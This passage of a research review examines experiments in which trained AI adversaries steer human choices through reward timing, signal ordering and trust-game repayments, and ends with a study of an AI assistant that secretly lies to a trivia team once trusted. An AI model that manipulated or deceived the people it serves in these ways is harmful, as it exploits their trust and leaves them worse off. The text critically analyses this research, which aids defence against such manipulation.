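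*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents this work as a case study in the security of interacting AI agents. In the Coin Game, an ordinary learner scored far worse against the adversary than against another ordinary learner, so the scores for that pairing don't support the paper's description of the adversary as guiding its partner toward "socially optimal cooperation". Two trained adversaries did cooperate when they played each other, and each scored 20.56.

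### Newer attacks and defences

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 again studies attacks that alter observations, which the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts among the most studied in the field. The survey also describes attacks that push the victim toward specific actions instead of just lowering its reward. These are closer to the bandit adversary's aim, although the victim need not be learning. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to alter observations.

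Some attacks change the agent's environment rather than its observations. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found that common agents are vulnerable to such changes and that existing defences may not suit them. An agent trained against false sensor readings learns to cope with inaccurate observations, whereas these attacks put it in unfamiliar situations that it observes accurately. Wang and Liu's defence first trains the agent on examples so that it avoids catastrophic failure, then trains it against an adversary by reinforcement learning.

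*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts the alternating training of Zhang, Chen and colleagues to off-policy learning, in which an agent can learn from stored experience from its earlier policies. The paper also notes that alternating training is hard to apply to inputs as large as the screen of an Atari game, and that some earlier defences failed once stronger attacks appeared.

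Cleaning the observations before the agent receives them takes less computation. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines three ways to do this. One adds a little random noise to counter the attacker's changes, another passes the observation through a network trained to reconstruct normal readings, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation. The agent then acts on the average of the three results. This should help when the methods make different errors, but an attacker could train an adversary against the agent and its filters together to find changes that still work after the averaging.

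A defence that has withstood every known attack may therefore still fail against a new one. The defended Ant robot earned 3,765 under the strongest of hundreds of adversaries, so its true worst case is 3,765 or lower. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses the lower limit, a reward below which no permitted attack can push the agent. If a certificate guaranteed the Ant robot 3,000, for example, its true worst case would lie between 3,000 and 3,765.

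None of these defences would help a learner in the bandit task, because the adversary there sends no false readings. A filter removes such readings and a certificate limits the harm they can do. A defence for the bandit task would have to change how the learner draws conclusions from genuine rewards, for instance by making it keep trying an action that has recently done badly.

### From simulated learners to real ones

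A simulation lets researchers find out why an adversary failed. If the adversary had steered the fitted model well but the actual Q-learner badly, the fault would have been in the model, since nothing else differed. With people, such a gap could also come from a change in the group of volunteers. Researchers can also restart a simulated learner from exactly the same state and give it a different sequence of rewards, which they can't do with a person.

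Simulation also allows an almost unlimited number of trials. Researchers can train millions of artificial learners from scratch to see which messages interfere with their learning, which they couldn't do with people. But more trials make the results more precise only for the simulated learner. If people don't learn like Q-learners, running two million sessions instead of two thousand doesn't make it any clearer how people would respond.

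The choice of learner also limits which strategies an adversary can learn in simulation. A Q-learner responds to rewards but doesn't detect whether they form a regular pattern. Training only on Q-learners would therefore not encourage an adversary to use such patterns, yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used a hand-written rule based on regular patterns to achieve an average bias of 69.8% in people.

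## Experiments that steer people with rewards

Dezfouli and colleagues recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, to play the bandit task against their trained adversary. On average, the participants chose the target action on 70% of trials. If people had no preference between the two actions and the adversary had no effect, fewer than one in a thousand experiments would give a result this far from 50%.

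### The adversary's tactics

To find out how the adversary steers people, Dezfouli and colleagues simulated it against the learner model and plotted two of the sessions.

In one session, the adversary starts by rewarding the target on every trial. Once the learner model has settled on the target, the adversary begins to use up the nontarget rewards by assigning them on trials when the model is unlikely to choose the nontarget option. It also stops rewarding the target every time, which saves target rewards for later and has little effect on the model's choices. For example, an adversary that uses 8 of its 25 target rewards on the first 8 trials has 17 left for the other 92, or about one for every five or six trials.

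The sparser rewards may also help keep people choosing the target. An action usually persists longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only some of the time rather than every time, which psychologists call the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. If the model still picks the nontarget action, the adversary briefly assigns target rewards more often until the model returns to the target.

In the other session, the learner model alternates between the two actions for a while. When it chooses the nontarget action and gets no reward, it tends to choose the target on the next trial. The adversary therefore assigns a nontarget reward right after each nontarget choice, which is one of the safest times because the learner is unlikely to collect it. The same timing would be risky with a learner that repeats its choices.

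Both sessions are simulations, so they don't establish which tactics worked on the 157 volunteers. Researchers could find out by removing one tactic at a time, such as adding target rewards after a nontarget choice, and measuring how much the bias in people's choices falls.

### Comparing the adversary with simpler schedules

Dezfouli and colleagues compared their result only with 50%. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of rewards can steer people, but not that training an adversary is a good way to find the timing, because a much simpler schedule might have done as well. The 484 people whose choices they used to fit the learner model had played static schedules under the same reward budget, so they could have provided a rough comparison.

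Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition in 2019. Entrants submitted reward schedules for the same task and with the same reward budget, and the organisers tested them on Mechanical Turk volunteers for the same pay. Static and dynamic schedules had separate tracks. Entrants also had to say whether they had used a quantitative model of choice, which made them "choice engineers", or psychological principles and intuition, which made them "choice architects".

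The organisers tested the entries by a method called successive rejects. It starts by trying every schedule on some volunteers, drops the schedules that do worst, and tries the survivors on more people. This concentrates the volunteers on the schedules that are hardest to tell apart. According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, 3,521 people took part, each playing against a single schedule. (They also give a total of 3,259, which matches the number of people who played schedules other than their two dynamic entries.)

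Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two versions of RaCaS, a dynamic rule they wrote by hand. The versions achieved average biases of 70.4% and 69.2%, higher than every other entry in either track. The table compares these results with those of the trained adversary and the leading static schedules.

| Schedule | Type | Average bias in people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | Dynamic | 70% |
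| RaCaS, first version | Dynamic | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Dynamic | 69.2% |
| Best static entry | Static | About 65% |
| Best static entry by the RaCaS designers | Static | About 64% |

The bias of about 65% for the best static entry is an estimate, based on the middle of each range by which RaCaS beat it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report these ranges as 3 to 8 percentage points for the first version of RaCaS and 2 to 7 for the second. Their test statistics imply that about 600 people played the static schedule, so chance should have shifted its average by little more than a percentage point.

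The 64% schedule came from its designers' intuition. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them, they placed target rewards early and either hid the nontarget rewards or left them to the end. To hide them, they relied on the idea that people rarely switch right after winning. This makes the trial after a target reward a good place for a nontarget reward, even if the schedule can't respond to a person's choices.

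The trained adversary gained 20 points over chance, but a static schedule that used no model of the learner and no information about the player's choices gained 14. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were in separate experiments, but they came from the same website and did the same task for the same pay. The advantage of training an adversary and letting it respond to each player may therefore be closer to 5 or 6 points than to 20.

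### Models against intuition

The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a summary of the results, adds that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, the model that matches the present moment to similar earlier ones. This schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

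This seems to conflict with the success of RaCaS, which uses no quantitative model. Both accounts can be right if the organisers' ranking covers only the static track. That is likely, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention an earlier paper by the organisers that described only that track. The CATIE schedule would then be the winner of the static track, at about 65%.

Even within the static track, the CATIE schedule's advantage over intuition depends on the comparison. It may have clearly beaten the intuitive schedules as a group, but it barely beat the best of them, at about 64%. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the difference between those two was not significant.

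In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a static schedule built for CATIE barely changed a Q-learner's choices, while one built for Q-learning worked well on it. With real people, the CATIE approach worked better. This suggests that CATIE is a better description than Q-learning of the habits that matter for steering people, although a better search for Q-learning schedules might have made the difference smaller.

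### How RaCaS works

RaCaS stands for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from colleagues who tested the designers' static schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers suspected that people enjoy being able to predict a reward, apart from the reward itself, so they wrote a rule that makes rewards follow a predictable pattern only on the target side.

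The pattern has six stages. During the first 11 trials, every second target choice brings a reward. The gap between rewards then grows and later shrinks, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of rewards a person who always chose the target would receive if the count of target choices restarted at each stage.

| Trials | Target choices that bring a reward | Rewards for a person who always chooses the target |
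|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second | 5 |
| 12–25 | Every third | 4 |
| 26–40 | Every fourth | 3 |
| 41–60 | Every fifth | 4 |
| 61–80 | Every fourth | 5 |
| 81–100 | Every third | 6 |

The total is 27, slightly more than the quota of 25, so with a loyal player the stages would spread the target rewards across the session and use up the quota shortly before the end.

If the player picks the nontarget action, RaCaS suspends the pattern until the player commits to the target again. This penalizes switching, because a player who has learned to expect a reward on every fourth target choice can no longer count on it after trying the other action. But a player who goes too long without a reward might give up on the target altogether, so RaCaS switches to an easier version of the pattern after ten unrewarded choices in a row.

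RaCaS assigns nontarget rewards only on trials when the target also carries a reward, or at the end of the session. A player who has noticed the pattern expects to win on the target on exactly the trials when it carries a reward, so they have the least reason to switch then. If they choose the target, they don't see the nontarget reward. When players often break the pattern, RaCaS has fewer chances to hide nontarget rewards this way and must leave more of them for the final trials.

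The average bias under RaCaS rose throughout most of the session. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured the difference between the target and nontarget rewards that each person found, divided by the total found. The average was 0.49, so about three quarters of the rewards a typical player found were on the target side.

These results don't show that people chose the target because they liked the pattern. RaCaS also rewards the target early, hides nontarget rewards and delays the rest. The trained adversary and the intuitive static schedule do much the same without a regular pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control, direct reinforcement or a dislike of uncertainty.

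A version of RaCaS with irregular gaps between rewards would test whether the regular pattern causes the bias. From trial 41 to trial 60, for example, each target choice could have a one-in-five chance of a reward, instead of every fifth one being rewarded. This would remove the regularity but keep the average reward rate the same. If the bias stayed near 70%, the pattern would not be the cause. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, along with asking players how confident they were about when rewards would come.

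Players also responded faster when choosing the target than when choosing the other side. This fits the idea that choosing the target had become routine, but people might respond faster to any option they had come to prefer.

### RaCaS and trained networks

RaCaS beat every entry in the competition, but the published ranking labels the other schedules by track, not by method, so it doesn't show whether any of them were trained networks. Dan and Loewenstein had trained a network to assign rewards dynamically when they announced the competition, but they reported results for it only with simulated learners.

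The closest comparison is Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which did not enter the competition. Its average bias of 70% is too close to the combined 69.8% for the two versions of RaCaS to say which did better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, meaning that the average bias was 1.16 standard deviations above 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between people. If Dezfouli and colleagues' volunteers varied as much, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be more than 3 points in either direction.

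Dezfouli and colleagues needed recorded choices from 484 people and a lot of simulation, but they didn't need a theory of what attracts people, and they used the same approach on two other tasks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues needed little data, but their rule suits only tasks in which a reward pattern can unfold over many choices.

A researcher could also combine them by adding the choices of RaCaS players to the data used to fit the learner model. The data would then include many examples of people responding to regular patterns, and training an adversary against the model could show whether other patterns work better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they chose several features of RaCaS arbitrarily, so it could probably be improved.

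The standard deviation of 17 points also means that RaCaS did not work on everyone. If the biases followed a bell curve, about one player in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their effect with those of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as making organ donation the default. They cite an analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished studies. However, players in the bandit task have no prior reason to prefer either square, and the adversary gets 100 chances to influence them. A person deciding what to eat or whether to donate organs often has a preference already, so RaCaS's effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to how well it would work on such choices.

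### What the players lost

People who played against RaCaS won about 25.4 rewards on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 25 they could expect from choosing by coin toss, so by this measure being steered did not reduce their rewards.

RaCaS players, however, won fewer rewards than players facing other schedules, and fewer than they could have. Those who chose the target on 40% to 60% of trials won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6. Under the other schedules, the corresponding averages were 30.6 and 28.6. RaCaS therefore cost the average player roughly three to five cents relative to the other schedules.

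Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute the lower winnings to people's attachment to the pattern. Many nontarget rewards came in the last few trials, where a player who kept exploring could find them. This explanation is plausible, but winnings could also affect bias. Someone who happens to find several nontarget rewards wins more and then has good reason to choose that side more often, so less biased players could win more through luck alone, even if nobody was attached to the pattern.

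### The gap between the model and the volunteers

The trained adversary's bias fell from 76.4% against the learner model to 70% against people. Chance is unlikely to explain this 6.4-point drop, since the margin of error is less than 3 points with 157 volunteers and the same spread between people as in the competition.

A difference between the groups of volunteers could explain the gap. If about 24% of the new volunteers clicked without looking at the outcomes and chose the target half the time, while the rest behaved exactly like the learner model, the average would fall to 70%. But the people whose choices Dezfouli and colleagues used to fit the model presumably included inattentive players too, and the model would partly reflect their behavior, so the new group would have needed considerably more of them.

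Covariate shift remains the other main explanation, since the model's data came only from static schedules. The adversary still kept about three quarters of the advantage over chance that it had in simulation when it played against people, so the model must have captured much of how they respond to rewards.

### Measuring how steering changes a player

George and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect steering from a person's choices. They fit networks with four cells to people's choices and then look for the networks' fixed points. Four cells gave the best predictions in all 25 cross-validation tests. The study appears as an abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

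*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) defines a fixed point as a state in which a network with constant inputs stays forever if nothing disturbs it. In Q-learning, for example, if an action's value starts at 0.5, its reward is always 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the value rises to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.74, and keeps approaching 1. The fixed point is 1, because the prediction error there is zero and the value no longer changes.

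This fixed point is stable, or an attractor, because a value slightly away from 1 moves back toward it. At an unstable fixed point, the smallest disturbance grows, as with a ball balanced on top of a hill.

In the bandit task, George and colleagues examined a fixed point, the preference that a fitted network would eventually reach if the player kept choosing one action and never won. They report that it moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. When they randomly shuffled the data between the two conditions, fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced a shift this large.

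The units appear to be log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing an action divided by the probability of not choosing it. A value of 0 means an even chance. If positive values favor the action that keeps failing, then after a long run of failures the network for ordinary players would choose that action 44% of the time, and the network for steered players would choose it 75% of the time.

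George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of preferences toward which people drift. But a player whose way of learning never changed could produce a similar shift. Consider a Q-learner with an added tendency κ to repeat its last choice, so that

log-odds of A = β(Q_A − Q_B) + κ

After many unrewarded choices of A, Q_A is close to 0 and the log-odds of choosing A settle at κ − βQ_B. Suppose β is 5 and κ is 1. In ordinary play, B is rewarded about a quarter of the time, so Q_B is about 0.25 and the log-odds are 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. If an adversary has hidden B's rewards, Q_B is close to 0 and the log-odds settle at 1.

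These settings are only an illustration, but they give a shift close to the reported one with the same learning rule and parameters in both conditions. The shift arises because the learner has had different experiences with B. To test this explanation, researchers could simulate such learners in both conditions, fit the four-cell networks to their choices and see whether the fixed point moves.

The results for the go/no-go task are harder to interpret. The attractor for no-go signals moved from −2.81 to +1.32, and the attractor for go signals split into several unstable fixed points. If these values are the log-odds of pressing the key, the chance of wrongly pressing it after a long series of no-go signals rose from 6% to 79%.

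People did not behave this way in Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go experiment, where the adversary caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials. Only a tenth of the trials had no-go signals, so long runs of them were probably rare or absent. The fitted network's behavior after such a run is therefore mostly extrapolation, and a large change in the network's behavior may correspond to a small change in people's.

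### Predicting who can be steered

George and colleagues also claim that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. They report that 36% of people resisted the adversary, and that these people started with almost no preference.

Such a prediction requires measurements of the same people before and during steering. George and colleagues don't name their dataset in the abstract, but they studied two of Dezfouli and colleagues' three tasks. In the bandit experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues had one group play normally and tested the adversary on another. If George and colleagues used these data, they had no separate session of ordinary play from the steered participants, so the "before" measurement must have come from somewhere else, such as the opening trials of the steered session.

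The slope may also be an artifact of how susceptibility is measured. If susceptibility means the change in a person's fixed point, then the baseline is both the predictor and the amount subtracted from the later value. This can produce a strong correlation even when the baseline doesn't predict the later value. Suppose one person starts at −1 and another at +1, and the adversary brings both to +1.1. Their changes are 2.1 and 0.1, so a baseline 2 units higher goes with a change 2 units smaller, which gives a slope of −1.

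Statisticians call the general pattern regression to the mean. People whose first measurement is extreme tend to have a more ordinary second one, partly because noise contributed to the first. A network fitted to one person's 100 choices would give a very noisy measurement.

The reported slope of −0.86 is close to −1. If George and colleagues measured susceptibility as a change, this slope implies that two people who start 1 unit apart end up on average only 0.14 units apart. Together with the correlation of −0.60, it also implies a correlation of about 0.12 between a person's baseline and their final fixed point, so the baseline accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in where people end up. This objection would not hold if susceptibility was measured independently of the baseline, for example as the share of target choices in a later session.

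Regression to the mean also doesn't obviously explain why the people who resisted started out nearly indifferent. If everyone moved toward +1.11, the people who changed least should have started near that value, not near 0. The way George and colleagues defined resistance may explain this.

A control group would help settle whether the baseline predicts susceptibility or just noise. One group could play an ordinary session followed by a steered one, while another played two ordinary sessions. If both groups showed a slope near −0.86, the baseline would be predicting noise.

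### Checking a service for hidden steering

George and colleagues propose an audit based on these measurements. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's recorded choices, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one action, and flag users whose fixed points have drifted outside the range seen in ordinary behavior.

The audit would need a lot of data from each user, because even a four-cell network has many weights to fit. Users of a popular app might easily provide enough, but a single bandit session of 100 choices probably would not.

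False alarms would also be a problem. If the ordinary range covered 95% of unsteered users, an audit of a service with a million users would flag 50,000 of them even if the service steered nobody. An auditor could reduce false alarms by averaging the fixed point across all users, since errors in individual measurements would largely cancel out. But that average might shift for an innocent reason, such as a real improvement in one option.

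An auditor with access to the service's own records could check more directly. The adversary burns nontarget rewards by assigning them mostly when the player is likely to choose the target, so the auditor could compare the assigned rewards, including those the player never saw, with a model's predictions of the player's next choice. A strong relationship would suggest that the service was timing its rewards to keep players from finding them.

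This check would work best against dynamic schedules. A static schedule assigns the same rewards whatever a player does, so the auditor would have to look for a relationship between the rewards and the average player's choices. That relationship would be harder to distinguish from coincidence, yet the competition's static schedules produced most of the bias that the dynamic ones did.

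## Experiments that steer people with stimuli, repayments and advice

The bandit adversary controls when a choice is rewarded. Dezfouli and colleagues' open-loop adversary for the go/no-go task had much less control. It could change only the order of the 315 go signals and 35 no-go signals, and it could not see how the person responded.

### Reordering the signals

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who saw the signals in random order, then tested the trained adversary on 139 others. The 139 made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. Chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand experiments. (The paper says at one point that 90% of the trials must be no-go. This is a slip, since 90% are go trials.)

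The adversary spread the 35 no-go signals over the whole task, with more of them toward the end. In the random-order data, people were more likely to press by mistake on a no-go trial late in the task, perhaps because they were tired or had got used to pressing. Saving all the signals for the very end would probably backfire, because people would then have to stay alert for only a short period.

Suppose, as a rough model, that the chance of a mistaken press on a no-go signal rises steadily from 14% at the start to 40% at the end, and that people never miss a go signal. They would make about 9.5 errors with a random order, and about 11.7 if reordering put every no-go signal in the second half. These match the averages from the experiment, but the adversary kept some no-go signals in the first half, so either the real trend was steeper than this or something besides time also mattered.

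The adversary didn't track how many trials had passed since the last no-go signal. If a long run of go signals makes it harder to hold back at the next no-go signal, an adversary that tracked this gap could probably cause more errors.

The effect is small in absolute terms. Errors rose from 2.7% to 3.3% of trials, or from 27% to 33% of no-go signals if nearly all the errors were mistaken presses. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the number of extra errors may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a minimal task. That is a fair defence of the method, which found a weakness with very little to control, but it doesn't show that the weakness is serious. The reported significance level implies that the groups differed by at least about 0.3 standard deviations, if a test on the averages would have given a similar result. By comparison, the hand-written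 RaCaS rule moved people's choices in the bandit task by 1.16 standard deviations.

Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the random-order group first and the adversary's group later, so the two groups may have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison. Randomly assigning people to the two conditions during the same weeks would have removed this doubt.

They also excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. The rule is sensible because someone who pressed the key on every trial without looking would make exactly 35 errors. It removed about a quarter of the random-order group. But it would also remove an attentive person whom the adversary pushed from 30 errors to 33, so it may hide part of the effect. The result also doesn't cover careless players, who might be either easier to push into errors or too inattentive for the order to matter.

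Nobody compared the adversary with a simple ordering chosen by hand, such as one that puts two thirds of the no-go signals in the second half. Such an ordering might do nearly as well, since the adversary's main tactic was to put more no-go signals late.

### Repaying an investor

In the trust game, the adversary is a trustee that decides how much of an investor's tripled money to return. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people invest with a trustee that picked its repayments at random. The paper calls this the "random investor" condition, although the people were the investors. People generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share, a tendency that an adversary can exploit.

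Another 209 people then played against the MAX adversary, which seeks the most money for itself, and 155 against FAIR, which seeks equal totals. Each unit was worth one cent to the person. MAX earned significantly more than either the random trustee or FAIR, and the gap between the two players' totals was significantly smaller with FAIR than with either of the others. (The paper names a test for paired measurements here, although the groups contained different people. It probably means the version for separate groups, which it used for the go/no-go task.)

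Dezfouli and colleagues show the earnings only in a chart. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same people as a comparison for language models, put MAX's average earnings at 273 units. An investor who never sent anything would finish with 200. To see what 273 means for the investor, let T be the total sent over the ten rounds and R the total returned:

Trustee's earnings = 3T − R

Investor's earnings = 200 − T + R

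If the trustee earns 273, it repays R = 3T − 273 and the investor earns 2T − 73. Investors therefore finished with more than the 200 they could have kept only if they sent more than 136.5 units in total, about 13.7 of the 20 available in each round. Someone who sent 12 units a round would finish with 167, which is 33 less than by sending nothing. So MAX's earnings alone don't show whether the typical investor lost money.

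MAX opened with high repayments, cut them sharply once the investor was sending more, and returned nothing in the last round. It also adjusted to the person, returning up to 75% of the tripled sum when someone sent only about 4 units in an early round. This gave up most of a small amount for the chance of larger amounts later.

MAX earned more than the random trustee, but this is weaker evidence of steering than it seems, because a trustee can also earn more just by returning less. The random trustee returned half of what it received on average, so it kept 1.5 units for every unit invested. A trustee that always returned 25% would keep 2.25, and would earn 50% more if people went on investing the same amounts. Comparing MAX with a trustee that returns 25% for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth would be more informative. The investments are better evidence of steering, because Zhang and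 colleagues report that people tended to keep investing a lot under MAX despite low repayments.

The adversaries did slightly worse against people than in simulation, and Dezfouli and colleagues again suggest this is because the groups of volunteers differed. In their supplement, versions of MAX trained with different settings earned roughly 260 to 300 units against the learner model, so the 273 earned against people is similar. One reason for the similarity may be that random repayments give the model some examples of a generous opening. A random trustee returns 75% or 100% in each of the first three rounds about 6% of the time, so only about 15 of the 232 investors would have seen this, but the recorded bandit players never faced a schedule that reacted to them.

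### Steering toward an even split

The FAIR adversary shows that the same method can serve a benign goal. When the investor sends 10 units, returning a third of the tripled sum leaves each player with 20. If the investor sends more, the adversary must return a larger share to keep the players equal, as the table shows.

| Investment | Trustee receives | Repayment for an even split | Each player earns |
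|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 (44%) | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |

The trustee can repay only in steps of 25%, so it can't return exactly a third in any one round, but it can reach an even split over several rounds. If the investor sends 10 units three times and the trustee returns 25% twice and 50% once, both players finish with 60. Dezfouli and colleagues report that FAIR returned around 30% on investments of about this size.

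Early in the game, FAIR made high repayments, as MAX did, even on investments too small for it to even out the two players' earnings (less than 5 units). Later it made its repayments proportional to the investment. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that a trustee balancing each round separately would have followed the same rule throughout. FAIR instead used the early rounds to raise investments to a level at which it could even out the players' total earnings. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a win for both sides, and note that people kept investing heavily even as FAIR's repayment rate fell from the third round on.

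FAIR differs from MAX only in the adversary's reward, and "fair" describes that reward loosely. If the investor sent 5 units every round and the trustee never returned anything, both would finish with 150. The adversary would get a perfect score, but the investor would have 50 units less than if they had sent nothing. An even split benefits the investor only if they send more than 10 units a round on average. FAIR seems to have avoided this outcome, but its reward didn't require it to. A designer who cared about the investor could reward the adversary for the smaller of the two totals, which is highest when the investor sends everything and each side finishes with 300.

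### Objections to benign steering

One objection is that steering bypasses a person's own judgement, even when the outcome is good. The volunteers consented online and an ethics committee approved the study, but agreeing to play a game is not the same as agreeing to have a program push one's choices toward a target. A defender of benign steering might reply that every trustee influences investors, since it has to repay something, and may as well do so to good effect. This is only partly convincing, because a random trustee also influences people but doesn't plan its repayments around how they will react.

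Some steering would still work if people were told about it. If FAIR announced that it meant to even out the two players' totals, an investor would have more reason to send money, because a larger investment would leave more for both. If MAX announced its aim, the sensible response would be to keep the money, at least in the last round. Researchers could test this by running both versions with the objective announced and comparing the investments. If steering works only while it is secret, people have good reason to distrust it, whatever its stated purpose. Disclosure needn't cover every detail, though. A person could ask an app to push them toward regular exercise without wanting to know when the next reward is due.

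Dezfouli and colleagues chose equality as the target on the investors' behalf, but some investors may have preferred to earn as much as possible. Letting people choose their own target would solve this problem in an exercise app, but not in a transaction between two parties who want different things.

Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A company could fit a learner model for a helpful purpose and later train a harmful adversary against it without collecting new data. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that knowing the weaknesses of human choice helps people detect and avoid attacks. CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency and Dezfouli's employer, made the same argument in a news release and called for proper governance. Dezfouli says there that the research is theoretical but its implications are "potentially quite staggering". That is a strong claim to base on an experiment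 that found two extra errors in 350 trials, though the bandit result supports it better. The adversaries already work to some degree, but none of the three experiments tested a defence, so the benefit to people who might be targeted is untested.

A 2021 blog post about the work of Dezfouli and colleagues is more optimistic. Its writer thinks manipulative AI has a bad reputation because of recommendation systems that maximize clicks without regard to people's welfare, and compares a "dumb" robot that everybody trips over with one that can model the people around it. The comparison is a good argument for predicting what people will do, but a robot can predict where someone will walk and simply move aside. The objections are to the further step of using that prediction to change where the person walks.

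### Advisers that model the people they advise

Advice makes this line harder to draw, because an adviser is supposed to affect what people do. Dieckow and Murena study an AI that makes suggestions which a user can accept or reject. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than having no help. For example, a chess program might suggest giving up a piece because this wins by force ten moves later. A player who accepts that suggestion but ignores the next few loses the piece and may get nothing for it. Dieckow and Murena's method therefore estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do after rejecting one. So even an adviser designed to help may need a model of the learner.

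An adversary can use such a model to do damage. An earlier experiment, *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), studied attacks on an AI adviser that aim to make people stop relying on it. By contrast, *Learning to Lie*, which appeared in 2025 and, in revised form, at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies an adviser that is meant to mislead people and can do so only while they still trust it.

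The researchers had 75 university students play a trivia game in 25 teams of three, with an AI assistant as the fourth member. In each of 25 rounds, the team picked a difficulty level and each player answered the question alone. The players then saw the AI's answer and discussed the question, and each divided 100 "influence points" among the four members according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points given to members with the right answer. For example, if a player gave 30 points to the AI and 20 to themselves, and only those two were right, the team scored 50 points from that player. After each round, the players learned who had been right.

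For the first ten rounds, the AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. After that, without telling the players, it became an adversary that decided in each round whether to lie. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that this player was wrong in that round. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers assumed that the AI would answer correctly when all three players were right and incorrectly when all three were wrong. In the second case, it didn't have to persuade anyone, because the team would score nothing however it divided its points.

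### Two models of trust

The researchers built one adversary on a cognitive model of trust and another on a neural network. In the cognitive model, trust in a teammate depends on how many right answers (n_s) and wrong answers (n_f) they have given, with weights w_s and w_f for how strongly each kind counts. Trust follows a probability distribution whose average is

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

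Suppose the AI has been right 8 times and wrong twice. If both weights are 1, average trust is 9/12, or 0.75, and another wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. If failures count three times as much as successes, average trust is 0.56 and another wrong answer lowers it to 0.47. The model uses different weights for people and for the AI, then rescales each player's trust in the four members so that the four values add up to 1.

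The data-driven model is a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units. It takes the round number, who is right in the current round and how accurate each member has been over the last five rounds, and predicts how the players will divide their points. The researchers tested both models on teams they had left out of the fitting. The network predicted the division of points best. The cognitive model did worse at this than assuming that everyone gets an equal share, though it was slightly better at predicting the team's total score. The ICLR version describes the cognitive model more favorably, as not lagging far behind.

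With only two actions and 15 rounds, the adversary could plan by searching possible continuations of the game instead of training a large network by trial and error. It searched to the end of the game with the cognitive model, but only five rounds ahead with the neural network, which took more computing. With the neural network, the adversary's reward was the negative of the team's score. With the cognitive model, it was the AI's expected harm compared with a team that had no AI, plus a term that discouraged too lopsided a mix of right and wrong answers.

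### How much the lies cost

Scores fell significantly for the thirteen teams that faced the network-based adversary (p < 0.01) but not for the twelve that faced the cognitive one (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05). The 2025 paper shows the size of the losses only in a chart. An unofficial online summary of the ICLR version gives them as 24% and 15%, figures best treated as approximate.

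These losses are measured by comparing each team's last 15 rounds with its own first ten. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because teams chose hard questions about as often in both phases, and the paper's table implies that average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%. A more serious problem is that a team loses points when a good adviser starts lying, even if the lies are badly timed. Suppose the three players are each right 42% of the time and always split the points equally among themselves and the AI. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, they collect about 50% of the available points. If the AI's accuracy drops to 30%, they collect 39%, a loss of 22% that doesn't depend on the model of trust.

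The experiment shows that a dishonest AI assistant can damage a team, but it only suggests that modelling the team's trust makes the damage worse. To test this, someone would need to compare the adversary with an AI that lies equally often but at random. The difference between the two adversaries is partial evidence, since both were trying to do harm, but the network-based one might have lied more often rather than at better moments.

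Teams facing the network-based adversary gave fewer and fewer points to the AI's answers as it made more mistakes. They did not clearly learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst, perhaps because the AI's lies often agreed with the best player, or because the players were too similar in skill to tell apart. Players also relied on the AI more when the questions were hard. In a chat from one early round, a team couldn't decide between two English counties, and a player leaned toward one "only because AI" had chosen it.

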